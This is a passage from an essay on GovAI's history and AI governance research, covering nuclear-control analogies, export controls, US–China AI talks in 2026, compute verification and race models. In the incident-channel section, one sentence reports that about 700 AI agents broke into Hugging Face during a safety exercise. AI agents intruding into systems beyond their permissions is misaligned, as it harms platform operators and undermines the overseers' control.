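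Dafoe told Wiblin and Harris that people got into AI strategy partly by emailing someone, perhaps Carrick Flynn, one of his colleagues at Oxford. The field had no regular conference of its own and no standard paper for newcomers to start with. Dafoe said the group had research ideas that nobody had written up, because building the community and speaking at events took so much of its time.

In 2018 the Oxford program became the Centre for the Governance of AI. According to GovAI's history, Dafoe founded it that year, but judging by its 2018 annual report, the change seems to have been more a new name for an existing group, chosen to signal its growth and its plans to grow further. Garfinkel instead counted from the Yale group, writing at the start of 2026 that GovAI was ten years old.

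The center was tiny, with a core of five full-time researchers according to the 2018 report. Two new project managers, Jade Leung and Markus Anderljung, together filled one and a half full-time posts. In the interview published that May, Dafoe had spoken of "almost a dozen" people, probably because he included part-time staff and the affiliates who came for stays from places such as Yale and ETH Zurich.

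This small team produced more than ten pieces of research in 2018, including Dafoe's research agenda and Zwetsloot's syllabus. More than 50 news outlets covered *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report on misuse risk that the group had largely prepared, and dozens cited Jeffrey Ding's report on China's AI strategy. This coverage gave newspaper readers little reason to associate the center with structural risk, a term that Zwetsloot and Dafoe introduced in their Lawfare article the following year.

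The largest sum in the annual report for 2018, £13.3 million from Open Philanthropy, went to FHI as a whole, which also worked on subjects other than AI governance. Open Philanthropy is a grantmaker with close ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for the ways of doing the most good. The group itself received $276,000 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies. It also collaborated with Baobao Zhang, a political scientist, on a $250,000 grant from the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund. These two grants total $526,000, although the group may not have had all of the second one to spend. The group also benefited from FHI's money and facilities, so its total support was worth more than $526,000 but far less than £13.3 million.

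### Visitors from international relations

By the end of 2019, GovAI's core had grown to seven researchers, with a network of 16 affiliates and collaborators. That year it hosted visits by three political scientists already established in IR: Robert Trager of the University of California, Los Angeles, Joslyn Barnhart of Wesleyan University and Sarah Kreps of Cornell. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, gave a public talk in Oxford on autonomous weapons, deterrence and stability. Colleagues would take notice if these scholars worked on AI. The economist Anton Korinek also visited, and other speakers included the security expert Bruce Schneier and Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy.

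The visits led to different degrees of involvement. Kreps wrote a paper on AI-generated misinformation with Miles Brundage, a GovAI affiliate. Horowitz later wrote two papers with GovAI researchers, using a survey of 524 people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. Trager and Barnhart became more involved, and by 2020 both were visiting senior researchers at the center.

Trager and Barnhart also worked with Dafoe on subjects other than AI. In 2020 the three and Elizabeth Saunders of Georgetown University published *The Suffragist Peace* in *International Organization*, a leading IR journal. They argued that giving women the vote was essential to the peace between democracies, because women tend to be less willing to use force. GovAI listed the article among its publications for the year, along with two forthcoming papers by Dafoe and others on coercion and provocation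 between states. An interest in the causes of war, and perhaps knowing Dafoe, may have done as much to bring Trager and Barnhart to Oxford as any argument about AI.

Workshops brought in other scholars for a day or two. In January 2020, GovAI hosted one on AI and international stability with the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. Later that year it helped organize a workshop at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, on how to build AI systems that can cooperate and help people do so. Fearon, whose work on why bargains fail had become part of the theoretical case for worrying about AI and war, spoke there. He was willing to discuss the subject with computer scientists, but not every speaker at such events was an IR scholar who had moved into AI governance.

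In 2020 the core team had nine researchers, four more than two years earlier. GovAI also had 21 affiliates and collaborators, and many of the people who did research under its name earned their living elsewhere. GovAI named Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute and the European Research Council as its funders for 2020, without giving amounts. The council is a public body that funds academic research, so some conventional academic money was available, but GovAI relied heavily on donors who were already worried about AI.

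### Leaving Oxford

GovAI decided to become an independent nonprofit after Dafoe was offered a senior role at DeepMind, according to its 2021 announcement, *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*. Oxford said that he couldn't hold both posts, and GovAI's status as a university research center depended on his appointment. The group had considered setting up a nonprofit before, mainly to escape the university's administrative burden and to have more freedom to expand. Most of its members already worked at other universities, companies and think tanks, so Oxford mattered less to them than it once had.

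The initial plan was for Dafoe to remain as a co-leader. A reader of the announcement asked how an organization led by a DeepMind employee could do independent research on regulation, since DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, and rules for AI companies could affect Alphabet's share price. GovAI replied that it would keep studying regulation, that people with a clear conflict of interest would withdraw from the relevant decisions, and that no one sector would have a majority on its board. The reader later retracted a claim that Alphabet was obliged to maximize its share price, but the objection doesn't depend on that claim. Researchers can soften their conclusions about an employer without being asked, and withdrawing from particular decisions does little to prevent similar bias in choosing which subjects to study.

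Dafoe became president, advising the organization and collaborating on research, while Garfinkel led it as acting director. When GovAI relaunched, Trager headed a strategic modelling team and Barnhart led applied research. Two of the three IR scholars who had visited in 2019 now held leading positions, so the center's links with the discipline had, if anything, become stronger outside the university. GovAI's list of publications for 2021 began with seven papers under the heading "Political Science and International Relations". Several were about AI or technology and the power of states. Others, such as one on reputations for resolve in a crisis, could have come from any group of IR scholars.

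GovAI raised $3.8 million in 2021 for the years ahead. The donors were Open Philanthropy, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, an anonymous nonprofit, the Long-Term Future Fund and the investor Jaan Tallinn, who gave through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. By July 2022, according to the EA Forum's reference page *Centre for the Governance of AI*, Open Philanthropy had given GovAI nearly $3 million in all, the Survival and Flourishing Fund more than $600,000, and Effective Altruism Funds more than $170,000. These sums probably overlap with the $3.8 million. Dafoe's work on cooperative AI also led to a separate $15 million foundation, whose money was not part of GovAI's budget.

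GovAI dates its independence to 2021, yet it called 2025 its "first full year as an independent organization". This is probably because, after leaving Oxford, it had the Centre for Effective Altruism as its fiscal sponsor, a charity that provides a legal home for a project without one. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, GovAI was formally incorporated before FHI closed in April 2024. By then FHI, where the Oxford group had started, no longer had any say over GovAI, and GovAI continued after the closure.

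### GovAI in 2025 and 2026

GovAI ended 2025 with 40 full-time staff, up from about 30 at the start of the year. This number includes visiting researchers and a large operations team, so it isn't comparable with the nine core researchers of 2020. The research team alone grew from 11 to 17. Spending almost doubled to $11.9 million, about 60 percent of it on staff. The main funders were still from the same circle: Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy. In April, GovAI moved its British office from Oxford to central London to be closer to the government and others it advises, and it planned to open a Washington office in 2026. Its 2026 *Team* page lists 60 people, including visitors.

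People with a background in IR still lead GovAI. Garfinkel, the executive director, has researched the causes of war as well as AI and security. Trager is international governance lead. Ding, who wrote the 2018 report on China and is now an assistant professor of political science at George Washington University, sits on the board. Dafoe and Barnhart remain affiliates but work at Google DeepMind.

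The research has changed more than the leadership. GovAI says its central focus is the threats that general-purpose AI systems may pose to security. To an IR scholar in 2018, "security" would have suggested deterrence, arms races and relations between states, but GovAI now mostly studies what an individual or small group could do with a powerful model, and what companies and regulators could do about it. In its report for 2025, GovAI described six main lines of research, none of them devoted to international governance: risk management in AI companies, threat modeling, US policy, the economics of AI, regulation of the most advanced systems, and AI agents.

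Luca Righetti's report on bioterrorism, which GovAI highlighted that year, is a good example of the newer work. He considered AI systems that raise the share of science graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points and help them plan an attack. He estimated that the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15 percent to 1 percent, or 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. Six specialists and five experienced forecasters reached similar middle estimates, all with high uncertainty. This misuse risk would remain much the same even if all governments were on excellent terms.

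The 2025 publication list also suggests a move away from international relations. Judging by their titles, only one of its 28 works, on how countries might share the benefits of AI, is mainly about relations between states. In 2021, seven papers were listed under political science and IR. The comparison is crude, because GovAI researchers were minor contributors to some of the later works and the older heading included papers unrelated to AI. But the difference is too large to be explained only by how the papers were labelled.

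Some of the original program has survived in other forms. In 2025 GovAI researchers criticized safety policies that let an AI company relax its precautions if a competitor has released a similarly risky model. One company relying on such a clause may add no danger, since the rival's model is already available, but if every company has one, a single careless release can lower everyone's standards. This is a structural risk among companies instead of states. GovAI also held a meeting with the British Foreign Policy Group, a think tank, on whether Britain could mediate between the United States and China.

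GovAI also seems to be partly returning to the older questions. It planned to expand its work in 2026 to include how states use AI, including for military purposes. Its job advertisement from that year, *Research Fellow*, lists "geopolitics of AI" among the topics its researchers work on. By June, GovAI's homepage featured a study of when general-purpose AI could enable autonomous drones to operate in contested environments.

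The change is surely due in part to a change in GovAI's audience. In 2018 it was trying to interest scholars in a technology that had few practical uses, and it could study general questions about power and cooperation. Governments and companies now ask it for advice on particular safety policies and laws, and theories of war are not much help in working out how to audit a laboratory. Some of the international work is also now done elsewhere. Trager directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a separate group at Oxford, the university that GovAI left. Before the 2026 AI summit in India, the initiative held a closed meeting in New Delhi with two policy institutes, Carnegie India and the Observer Research Foundation.

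## What did they want to know about states and institutions?

The Oxford group had a long list of questions before it had many people to work on them. Dafoe drafted *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* in July 2017 and released the first full version in August 2018. He thanked AI safety researchers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Jan Leike, and IR scholars such as Kenneth Schultz, who studies bargaining and war, and Duncan Snidal, who studies international institutions.

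Dafoe left the technical problem of building safe AI to AI safety researchers. He wanted governance to make it more likely that the people building and using advanced AI would have the goals, time, resources and organizational support to do so for humanity's benefit. He saw four sources of catastrophe: a totalitarian state too secure to overthrow, war between great powers, superhuman systems with the wrong goals, and competition that erodes values. Only the danger from superhuman systems was a standard subject of AI safety research.

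The agenda contained the idea that Zwetsloot and Dafoe would call structural risk the following year. In the agenda, Dafoe used the term "AI systemic risks" and described this perspective as relatively neglected.

### Three clusters of questions

Dafoe divided AI governance into three clusters and compared it to building a new city. In this comparison, the technical landscape is the price and strength of steel. AI politics is the developers, residents and businesses who want different things and may harm one another. Ideal governance is the master plan they would draw up if they could cooperate. In later slides, Dafoe (2019) added policy, which turns long-term goals into practical steps.

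Even the technical questions had a political purpose. Dafoe wanted to know how much safety adds to the cost of developing a system, because the answer affects how much governance the world needs. It might add 1 to 10 percent if safety is easy, 10 to 100 percent if it is moderately hard, and more than that if it is very hard. Suppose the same percentages apply to development time, and a developer on a two-year project is six months ahead of its rival. It can extend the project by up to 25 percent to work on safety without losing its lead. It could therefore handle the easy case alone, but in most of the moderate range it would need either the rival's cooperation or a government that forced both to wait.

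On AI politics, Dafoe asked when a government would take control of AI research or make it secret, and whether countries such as Canada could keep the benefits of their investments or would lose their talent to Silicon Valley. He also asked what might cause an "AI Sputnik" moment. American intelligence had followed Soviet progress before Sputnik's launch in 1957, and the Eisenhower administration played down the satellite's importance to the public, but public alarm changed US technology policy within months. Dafoe thought the closest equivalent so far was AlphaGo's success at Go, though mostly in countries such as China, Japan and South Korea, where people value the game highly.

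Ideal governance was the least developed cluster. Dafoe asked who should make which decisions, under what voting rules, and how an institution could reassure powerful countries without falling under the control of one of them. He suggested that agreeing to share AI's wealth might be easier now, while nobody knows who will own it. Since political scientists had long studied how to design constitutions and restrain rulers, he wanted the field to learn from them and recruit them "rather than trying to reinvent good governance".

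Dafoe also considered what kind of international body could prevent or end a race. He described four models, in increasing order of power:

- An agency could set common safety standards, so that everyone knows what compliance means. Dafoe thought this was feasible and almost certainly worth pursuing.
- A body like the World Trade Organization or the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could also check compliance and authorize states to punish violations.
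- A stronger institution could enforce the rules itself.
- An "Atomic Development Authority" for AI could hold a monopoly on the dangerous technology, outside the control of the great powers.

### The failed plan to control atomic energy

The last of these models is named after a plan for international control of atomic energy, which the American representative Bernard Baruch presented to a new United Nations commission on June 14, 1946. He told the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). Like the Acheson-Lilienthal Report on which it built, the plan would have put an international organization in control of all dangerous nuclear work and the raw materials.

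Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studied how scientists and policymakers dealt with this problem between 1944 and 1951. Waqar Zaidi, a historian, had also written about attempts to place aviation under international control. The two found that a radical scheme can win broad support when a technology threatens humanity's existence, but that the support may be weak or cynical. They thought technical experts who understood politics could play an important role, as could the public, although it could be poorly informed and easy to manipulate. They thought policy was more likely to come from muddling through than from a clear grand strategy.

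*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of work comparing AI with nuclear technology, reports their argument that secrecy can damage an organization's ability to deliberate and undermine the trust that cooperation requires. It lists secrecy among the reasons the Baruch Plan lost support, along with growing Cold War hostility, concerns about sovereignty and domestic political maneuvering. This creates a dilemma for AI, since a leading developer may want secrecy to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, but rivals may see that secrecy as a reason to fear the developer.

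The Baruch Plan also had a commitment problem. The Soviet Union would have had to accept intrusive inspections in return for a promise that the United States would eventually give up its bombs, as the LessWrong post *you need to know about the baruch plan* points out. The Soviets demanded changes, and the talks dragged on until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. The commission was gone by 1952, and the IAEA, which began work in 1957, was much weaker than the authority Baruch had proposed.

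This history is good evidence that governments can seriously discuss giving up control of a powerful technology. Zaidi and Dafoe considered the immediate postwar period a rare moment when great powers talked about avoiding an arms race and influential people were genuinely willing to give up a monopoly. But a single failure with several plausible causes can't show how often such an effort would succeed. Dafoe warned that lessons from cases like this might transfer poorly to AI, which involves different countries, private companies and a broader set of interests.

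The two technologies also differ in what people knew about the danger. BlueDot's compilation *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* notes that the world had seen nuclear weapons destroy cities before governments discussed how to control them. The dangers of AI might not be demonstrated as clearly in time. People once expected enormous commercial benefits from atomic energy too, including electricity "too cheap to meter", a phrase that the law article *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) recalls. But in 1946 those benefits lay in the future, and no private industry depended on them. Under an agreement to restrict AI, companies and governments would have to give up some of the income and military advantages they already have.

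### What governments try to keep for themselves

Unlike the atomic bomb, AI did not begin as a secret government project. In her 2019 Oxford doctoral thesis, *Who Will Govern Artificial Intelligence?*, Jade Leung, who later moved into government, compared AI with technologies over which the state had less control. She modeled the politics among the state, firms and researchers over the life cycle of a strategic general-purpose technology. Each has its own goals, resources and constraints, so two of them may need each other at one stage and come into conflict at another. She tested the model on aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography in the United States and concluded that it matched much of their history, as well as AI's development up to that point.

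In aerospace, the military and NASA paid for much of the work and were the most important customers, which gave them a lot of influence. In biotechnology, scientists paused some experiments with recombinant DNA and met at Asilomar in 1975 to agree on precautions, before the government issued guidelines. In cryptography, American intelligence had a large lead until academics published a new kind of encryption in the 1970s, and by the 1990s companies wanted to sell it around the world. These cases suggest that control depends on who pays for a technology, who understands it and who wants to buy it. The comparison with AI is weakest on money, because private companies have paid for most of the leading systems. All three cases are American, so they offer little evidence about how the Chinese state would deal with its own AI companies.

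Governments may try hardest to control a technology once they consider it strategic, but officials use that word for almost anything they want to protect. Jeffrey Ding and Dafoe tried to define it in *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (2020). They argued that an asset deserves a government's special attention if it is important, if firms or armed forces left to themselves would not manage it in the national interest, and if the effects give one country an advantage over its rivals. These factors multiply, so a very low score on one makes the product low. With invented scores from 0 to 1, an asset that scores 0.9 for importance, 0.1 on the second factor and 0.9 on the third gets 0.081. A less important asset that scores 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6 gets 0.18, so it is more strategic.

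Ding and Dafoe described three ways private incentives can fail. In some industries, an early lead is such an advantage that latecomers can hardly enter. Some technologies serve as infrastructure for the whole economy, so their developers receive only a small part of the benefit. A country may also depend on a foreign supplier that could cut it off. AI could be strategic in all three ways because it benefits from scale, has uses across the economy and needs advanced chips.

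They applied this scheme to the technological rivalry between the United States and Japan in the late 1980s. Japan did not overtake the United States, though many Americans had feared it would, so the case is a warning against treating every foreign success as a threat. But Japan was an ally under American military protection. Overestimating or underestimating Chinese AI could have far more serious consequences.

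Governments can use export controls to keep a strategic technology from a rival. In 2018 the US government began considering them for emerging technologies, including AI. Leung, Sophie-Charlotte Fischer and Dafoe discussed the difficulties in *Export Controls in the Age of AI*, a 2019 article for the national-security site War on the Rocks. Traditional controls work best on goods that a government can identify and that few countries make, but AI researchers publish many of their methods, and the same software can serve a hospital or an army. Encryption was a discouraging precedent. The US government had treated strong encryption as a weapon for export purposes, but relaxed most of the rules by 2000 after companies complained they were losing business to foreign competitors.

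The comparison with encryption does not hold for hardware. Advanced AI needs large numbers of specialized chips, which few companies can make, and in 2022 the United States began restricting China's access to them. On November 16, 2026, it added a rule that, according to HeadTopics' news summary *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, requires licenses to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil but exempts companies based in the United States. The rule is meant to prevent Chinese firms from using the chips through data centers in other countries.

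### Arms control and central institutions

Unlike export controls, which let one side keep an advantage, arms control requires both sides to accept a limit. *How Viable Is International Arms Control for Military Artificial Intelligence?* (2019), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, considers whether this could work for military AI and draws three lessons from nuclear weapons. First, international norms and institutions slowed the spread of the bomb, even though many more countries could have built one. Second, organized groups of experts helped make arms control possible by developing shared ideas about it. Third, complex, tightly connected systems sometimes fail in ways their operators can't anticipate. Maas expected this of many military AI systems, so he thought promises of "meaningful human control" were largely inadequate.

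The lesson about experts probably transfers best, since AI researchers in different countries read one another's work and often know one another. Compliance with norms against AI weapons will be harder to monitor. A state can count another's missile silos from space, but two drones that look identical may run software that gives them very different degrees of autonomy, and their owner can change that software quickly. AI also has many military uses that hardly anyone wants to ban, such as maintenance and logistics.

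Even if states wanted common rules, they would still have to decide whether to put one organization in charge. Peter Cihon, Maas and Luke Kemp examined this choice in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance Be Centralised?* (2020), drawing on the history of other international regimes. A central body can have more political power, and it saves governments from duplicating work or attending many separate meetings. It may also stop countries from taking each dispute to whichever forum suits them best. But it can be slow and brittle, and strict rules tend to put off the countries whose participation matters most.

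World trade shows both the benefits and the limits of a central institution. The World Trade Organization gave its members common rules and a way to settle disputes, but the negotiations it began in 2001 never produced the broad agreement its members wanted. A body for AI might have even more trouble keeping up, because AI models change much faster than tariffs. Cihon, Maas and Kemp concluded that an institution's design matters more than centralization itself, and that locking in a bad structure could be worse than leaving authority fragmented. They expected fragmentation to last for the time being and recommended watching whether the separate institutions learned to coordinate.

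### Firms, smaller states and people already harmed

Questions about arms races and the failure to control nuclear technology can give the impression that only the United States and China matter. Critics could reasonably say that this focus on great powers leaves out the companies that build most of the leading systems, the smaller countries that live with the results, and the people who have already suffered from surveillance or biased software.

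The charge is least convincing for companies. Dafoe included a section on international political economy, the study of how politics and wealth affect each other across borders. In it, he asks whether a few firms will capture most of the value of AI, and whether countries will cut taxes to attract them. Firms are also one of the three main actors in Leung's model.

In the same section, Dafoe noted that countries without AI industries fear being shut out of the most profitable part of the world economy, and he asked how they could find a useful specialty or capture some of the profits. But he wrote that this research is most relevant until AI provides a strategic military benefit, after which security will probably dominate or at least strongly influence economic decisions. A country such as Malaysia is then likely to matter to the great powers mainly as a place where their rivals might get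 chips.

The agenda has least to offer people already harmed by AI. Dafoe mentions that Google's image software labeled photographs of Black people as gorillas, but he uses the case to show that removing the label was a patch that would not generalize. He values near-term security problems partly as practice for larger ones. He explains in the preface that he focused on extreme risks because he was writing for scholars and donors who prioritize them, and that he didn't mean to imply these risks were the most important. This is a fair reason for one document to have a narrow scope, but it is less satisfying as a plan for a whole field, because the people who define a field's first questions also influence whom it hires and which institutions it recommends. Dafoe does ask what different publics and cultures want from AI, but in the cluster he admits is the least developed.

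### International control in 2026

In the agenda, Dafoe suggested that countries are more likely to cooperate on AI when they see a strong shared interest in doing so, trust each other reasonably well, agree on what compliance means and can check it quickly. He also thought cooperation was more likely if nobody gained much from cheating and a country that kept its word would not face disaster if another cheated. He thought AI did badly on agreement about compliance, verification and the incentives to cheat. One of the few hopeful signs in 2018 was that China and the West had a more cooperative relationship than the rivals in earlier arms races.

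By 2026 that relationship was worse in some ways, but the two governments were discussing AI. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May to start an official dialogue on it (TAG24, *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent initially emphasized the misuse risk of non-state actors obtaining powerful models. After a second summit in Washington in September, the governments announced a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The White House said the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Trump prefers that term to "artificial intelligence", and China's foreign ministry said it respected the wording but kept using the older term (Mint, *US-China AI hotline*).

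The incident channel addresses a problem that IR scholars know well. If an AI agent from an American company accidentally shut down a Chinese hospital, Beijing might think Washington had ordered an attack. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mentions a precedent, in which nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first have to require its companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then need to agree on a threshold for warning each other. Even a good channel would only help the two governments interpret an incident, without giving either a reason to slow down.

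Bessent said in a November speech, quoted by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, that he also expected the countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced AI models before release. This could eventually lead to common standards, the least ambitious of Dafoe's four models, but for now there is no agency and no agreed standard. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on November 17 that the talks had not yet taken place, and that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

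Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, three days after Washington announced its new chip rule. Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions using AI. The promise does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the Chinese account, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi called more generally for AI to remain under human control. An unwritten promise can still help establish a norm, but Maas's objection applies to this one. An officer who has seconds to approve a machine's recommendation is involved in the decision without really controlling it. Trump also said at the summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

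The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough from Shenzhen, although China promised more cooperation on AI in its readout. The two leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thought the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most the two countries could achieve. He argued that the United States is ahead in AI, but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. On this view, neither country has much reason to accept a limit that might lock in its current position.

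Research on verification has advanced more than the diplomacy. In 2018, Dafoe asked whether outsiders could check an AI system without learning its developer's secrets. Yonadav Shavit proposed one way in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. The developer would keep records that let an inspector confirm how the training had produced the snapshot, and governments would track chip sales so that nobody could secretly collect enough chips for a large project. Chips would play a role something like uranium's in the 1946 plans, as a scarce physical ingredient that inspectors could count.

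Mauricio Baker and colleagues went further in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). They identified six largely independent ways for states to check compliance with rules on large-scale AI, including security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and programs for whistleblowers. A government that defeated one method could still be caught by the others. But some of the technology doesn't exist yet or hasn't been seriously tested against attempts to break it, and Baker and colleagues warned that the system would need safeguards against abuse. It would also cover only work that uses thousands of advanced chips, so it would be much less effective if better methods let developers build dangerous systems with far fewer.

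*Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) draws lessons for AI from agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, among others. The ban on chemical weapons has an international inspectorate, but the ban on biological weapons doesn't, because negotiations to add a verification system collapsed in 2001. Small AI systems may be more comparable to biology, since they are easy to hide and have many legitimate uses, but the largest training runs still depend on equipment that is hard to hide.

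## Is AI development a race, and does racing make it less safe?

Governments and companies give up more by accepting limits on AI if they are competing to develop it first. People who call this competition a race usually believe that the winner will gain a great deal, and many also fear that trying to win makes everyone less careful. Political scientists helped model this possibility mathematically, but several of them doubted that AI development was a race.

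A technology race is a competition to develop a technology first, in which competitors may give up safety for speed. An arms race is the military case between rival states, and scholars use the term more strictly than journalists do. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) applied Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, in which competition between comparable rivals makes their military spending grow abnormally fast. Wallace defined normal growth as 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and arms race growth as above 10 percent. By one estimate, the US Defense Department spent $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, or about 0.7 percent of its budget. Doubling that sum in a year would have increased its total budget by only 0.7 percent.

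Paul Scharre, who studies military technology at the Center for a New American Security, concluded that there was no AI arms race, although countries might well be in a technology race to adopt AI across their economies. In a later interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, he said AI accounted for roughly 1 percent of the defense budget and called the contest between the United States and China an "adoption competition".

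Scharre acknowledged that spending is an imperfect measure, because nobody can count AI systems the way they count battleships. Cheap software could also change the military balance without showing up in a budget. CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018) also treats AI as a general-purpose technology but predicts many AI arms races, involving numerous countries and, in some cases, violent groups. Much of this disagreement is about what to call the competition. Whether it makes AI less safe is a separate question, because competitors can cut corners without spending much.

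### A race between development teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins.

The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's level of safety, and otherwise causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team, where *e* is the enmity between them. If *e* is 0, the teams don't care who wins, and if it is 1, a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

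Suppose two teams know that their capabilities are 0.8 and 0.5, and that *e* is 1. The weaker team gets nothing if it loses, so it is willing to give up almost all its precautions to bring its score close to 0.5. The stronger team can keep a safety level of about 0.3 and still win. Even though it wins, the chance of disaster is about 70 percent.

With *e* at 0.5, the stronger team can raise its safety to 0.6, for a score of 0.2. To beat that, the weaker team would have to cut its own safety below 0.3, which would make winning worth less than 0.3 to it. Losing is worth 0.3, a 60 percent chance of half the value of a success, so the weaker team has no reason to cut further. The chance of disaster falls to 40 percent. In general, when everyone's capability is known, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

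The calculation changes if teams don't know even their own capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the situation in 2013, when organizations knew their resources but had little idea how hard AI would be to build. With *n* teams, one that cuts its safety *s* by a small amount *x* raises its chance of winning by *x*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *es*. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case the cut only makes disaster more likely. The gain and loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*), so more teams or more enmity mean less safety. The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give the following chances of disaster when *μ* is 1.

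| | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In every row, disaster is least likely when teams don't know any team's capability, including their own. If teams already know their own capability, learning their rivals' lowers the risk in the rows with moderate enmity, but it can also raise it. If *μ* is 2, so that capability matters more, two teams with maximum enmity have a 33 percent chance of disaster when each knows only its own capability and 42 percent when each also knows the other's. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks if it is weak, but a weak team wins only when all the others are weak too. A team that can see its rivals may take large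 risks even if it is strong, when another strong team is close behind.

Extra teams usually add to the danger, except when teams know only their own capabilities and capability matters a lot. With enmity (*e*) at 0.5 and the importance of capability (*μ*) at 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk slightly, from 4.7 to 4.0 percent, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team. Armstrong and colleagues still thought that encouraging teams to merge would usually help, and they recommended building trust and sharing discoveries to reduce enmity. They acknowledged that these aims can conflict with secrecy, which lowers the risk in some versions of the model but makes agreements harder to reach.

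The percentages aren't forecasts, since nobody knows the real value of *μ* or *e*. The model assumes that safety always slows a team down, but some safety work improves a developer's position if customers or armies prefer reliable systems. It also assumes that every team understands the danger it is creating. Developers who underestimate that danger may take too few precautions even without a rival.

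### What rivals know about each other

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score is certain to win, but in real research a weaker team may get lucky. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps the choice between safety and performance but adds luck. In a race between two states, a state whose performance is ahead by *d* has a 1/(1 + exp(−*md*)) chance of winning, where *m* measures how decisive the race is. In a more decisive race, the same lead gives a better chance of winning.

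Suppose two equally capable states are taking the same precautions, and then one cuts its safety by 0.2. Its chance of winning rises from 50 to 55 percent if *m*, the decisiveness of the race, is 1, and to 88 percent if *m* is 10. Cutting safety gains a state much more in the more decisive race, and Emery-Xu and colleagues found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous.

Decisiveness also affects whether states should know each other's capabilities. A state that learns it is far behind may give up, which lowers the risk, but two states that learn they are close may abandon their precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the second effect is stronger only in highly decisive races. In one simulation with high enmity, public knowledge became the more dangerous condition once *m* rose above 6. AI companies publish test results with most new models, so their competition is closer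 to the public case than the race for the atomic bomb was, although they may keep their best work secret.

In the basic version of the model, only the winner can cause a disaster. In a second version, the loser's experiments are dangerous too, and both states take less care because each bears the full loss in performance from its own precautions, which remove only part of the danger. Races among AI companies probably resemble the second version, since any company could cause an accident while testing a system.

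Emery-Xu and colleagues supported the argument with examples from the history of the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so it was unclear how much extra effort would help, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb was possible. The United States spent heavily on it and eventually went ahead with the first test, although some physicists still worried that it could ignite the atmosphere. But they also note that the United States kept taking unnecessary risks after Germany was clearly going to lose the war. Fear of a German bomb can't explain those risks, so a program that begins as a race may stay reckless for other reasons.

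The missile race of the 1950s shows how a bluff can backfire. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were producing missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded by building more missiles. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000. If the Soviets had proved how few missiles they had, the Americans might have built fewer.

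These cases illustrate the model better than they test it. The missile buildup was largely an arms race in Wallace's sense, and the number of missiles is little evidence of how carefully either side built them. Emery-Xu and colleagues also use South Africa's secret nuclear program as an example of a small gap with a capable leader. That description is strange because South Africa built only a handful of bombs while the superpowers had thousands.

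### Frustrated laggards

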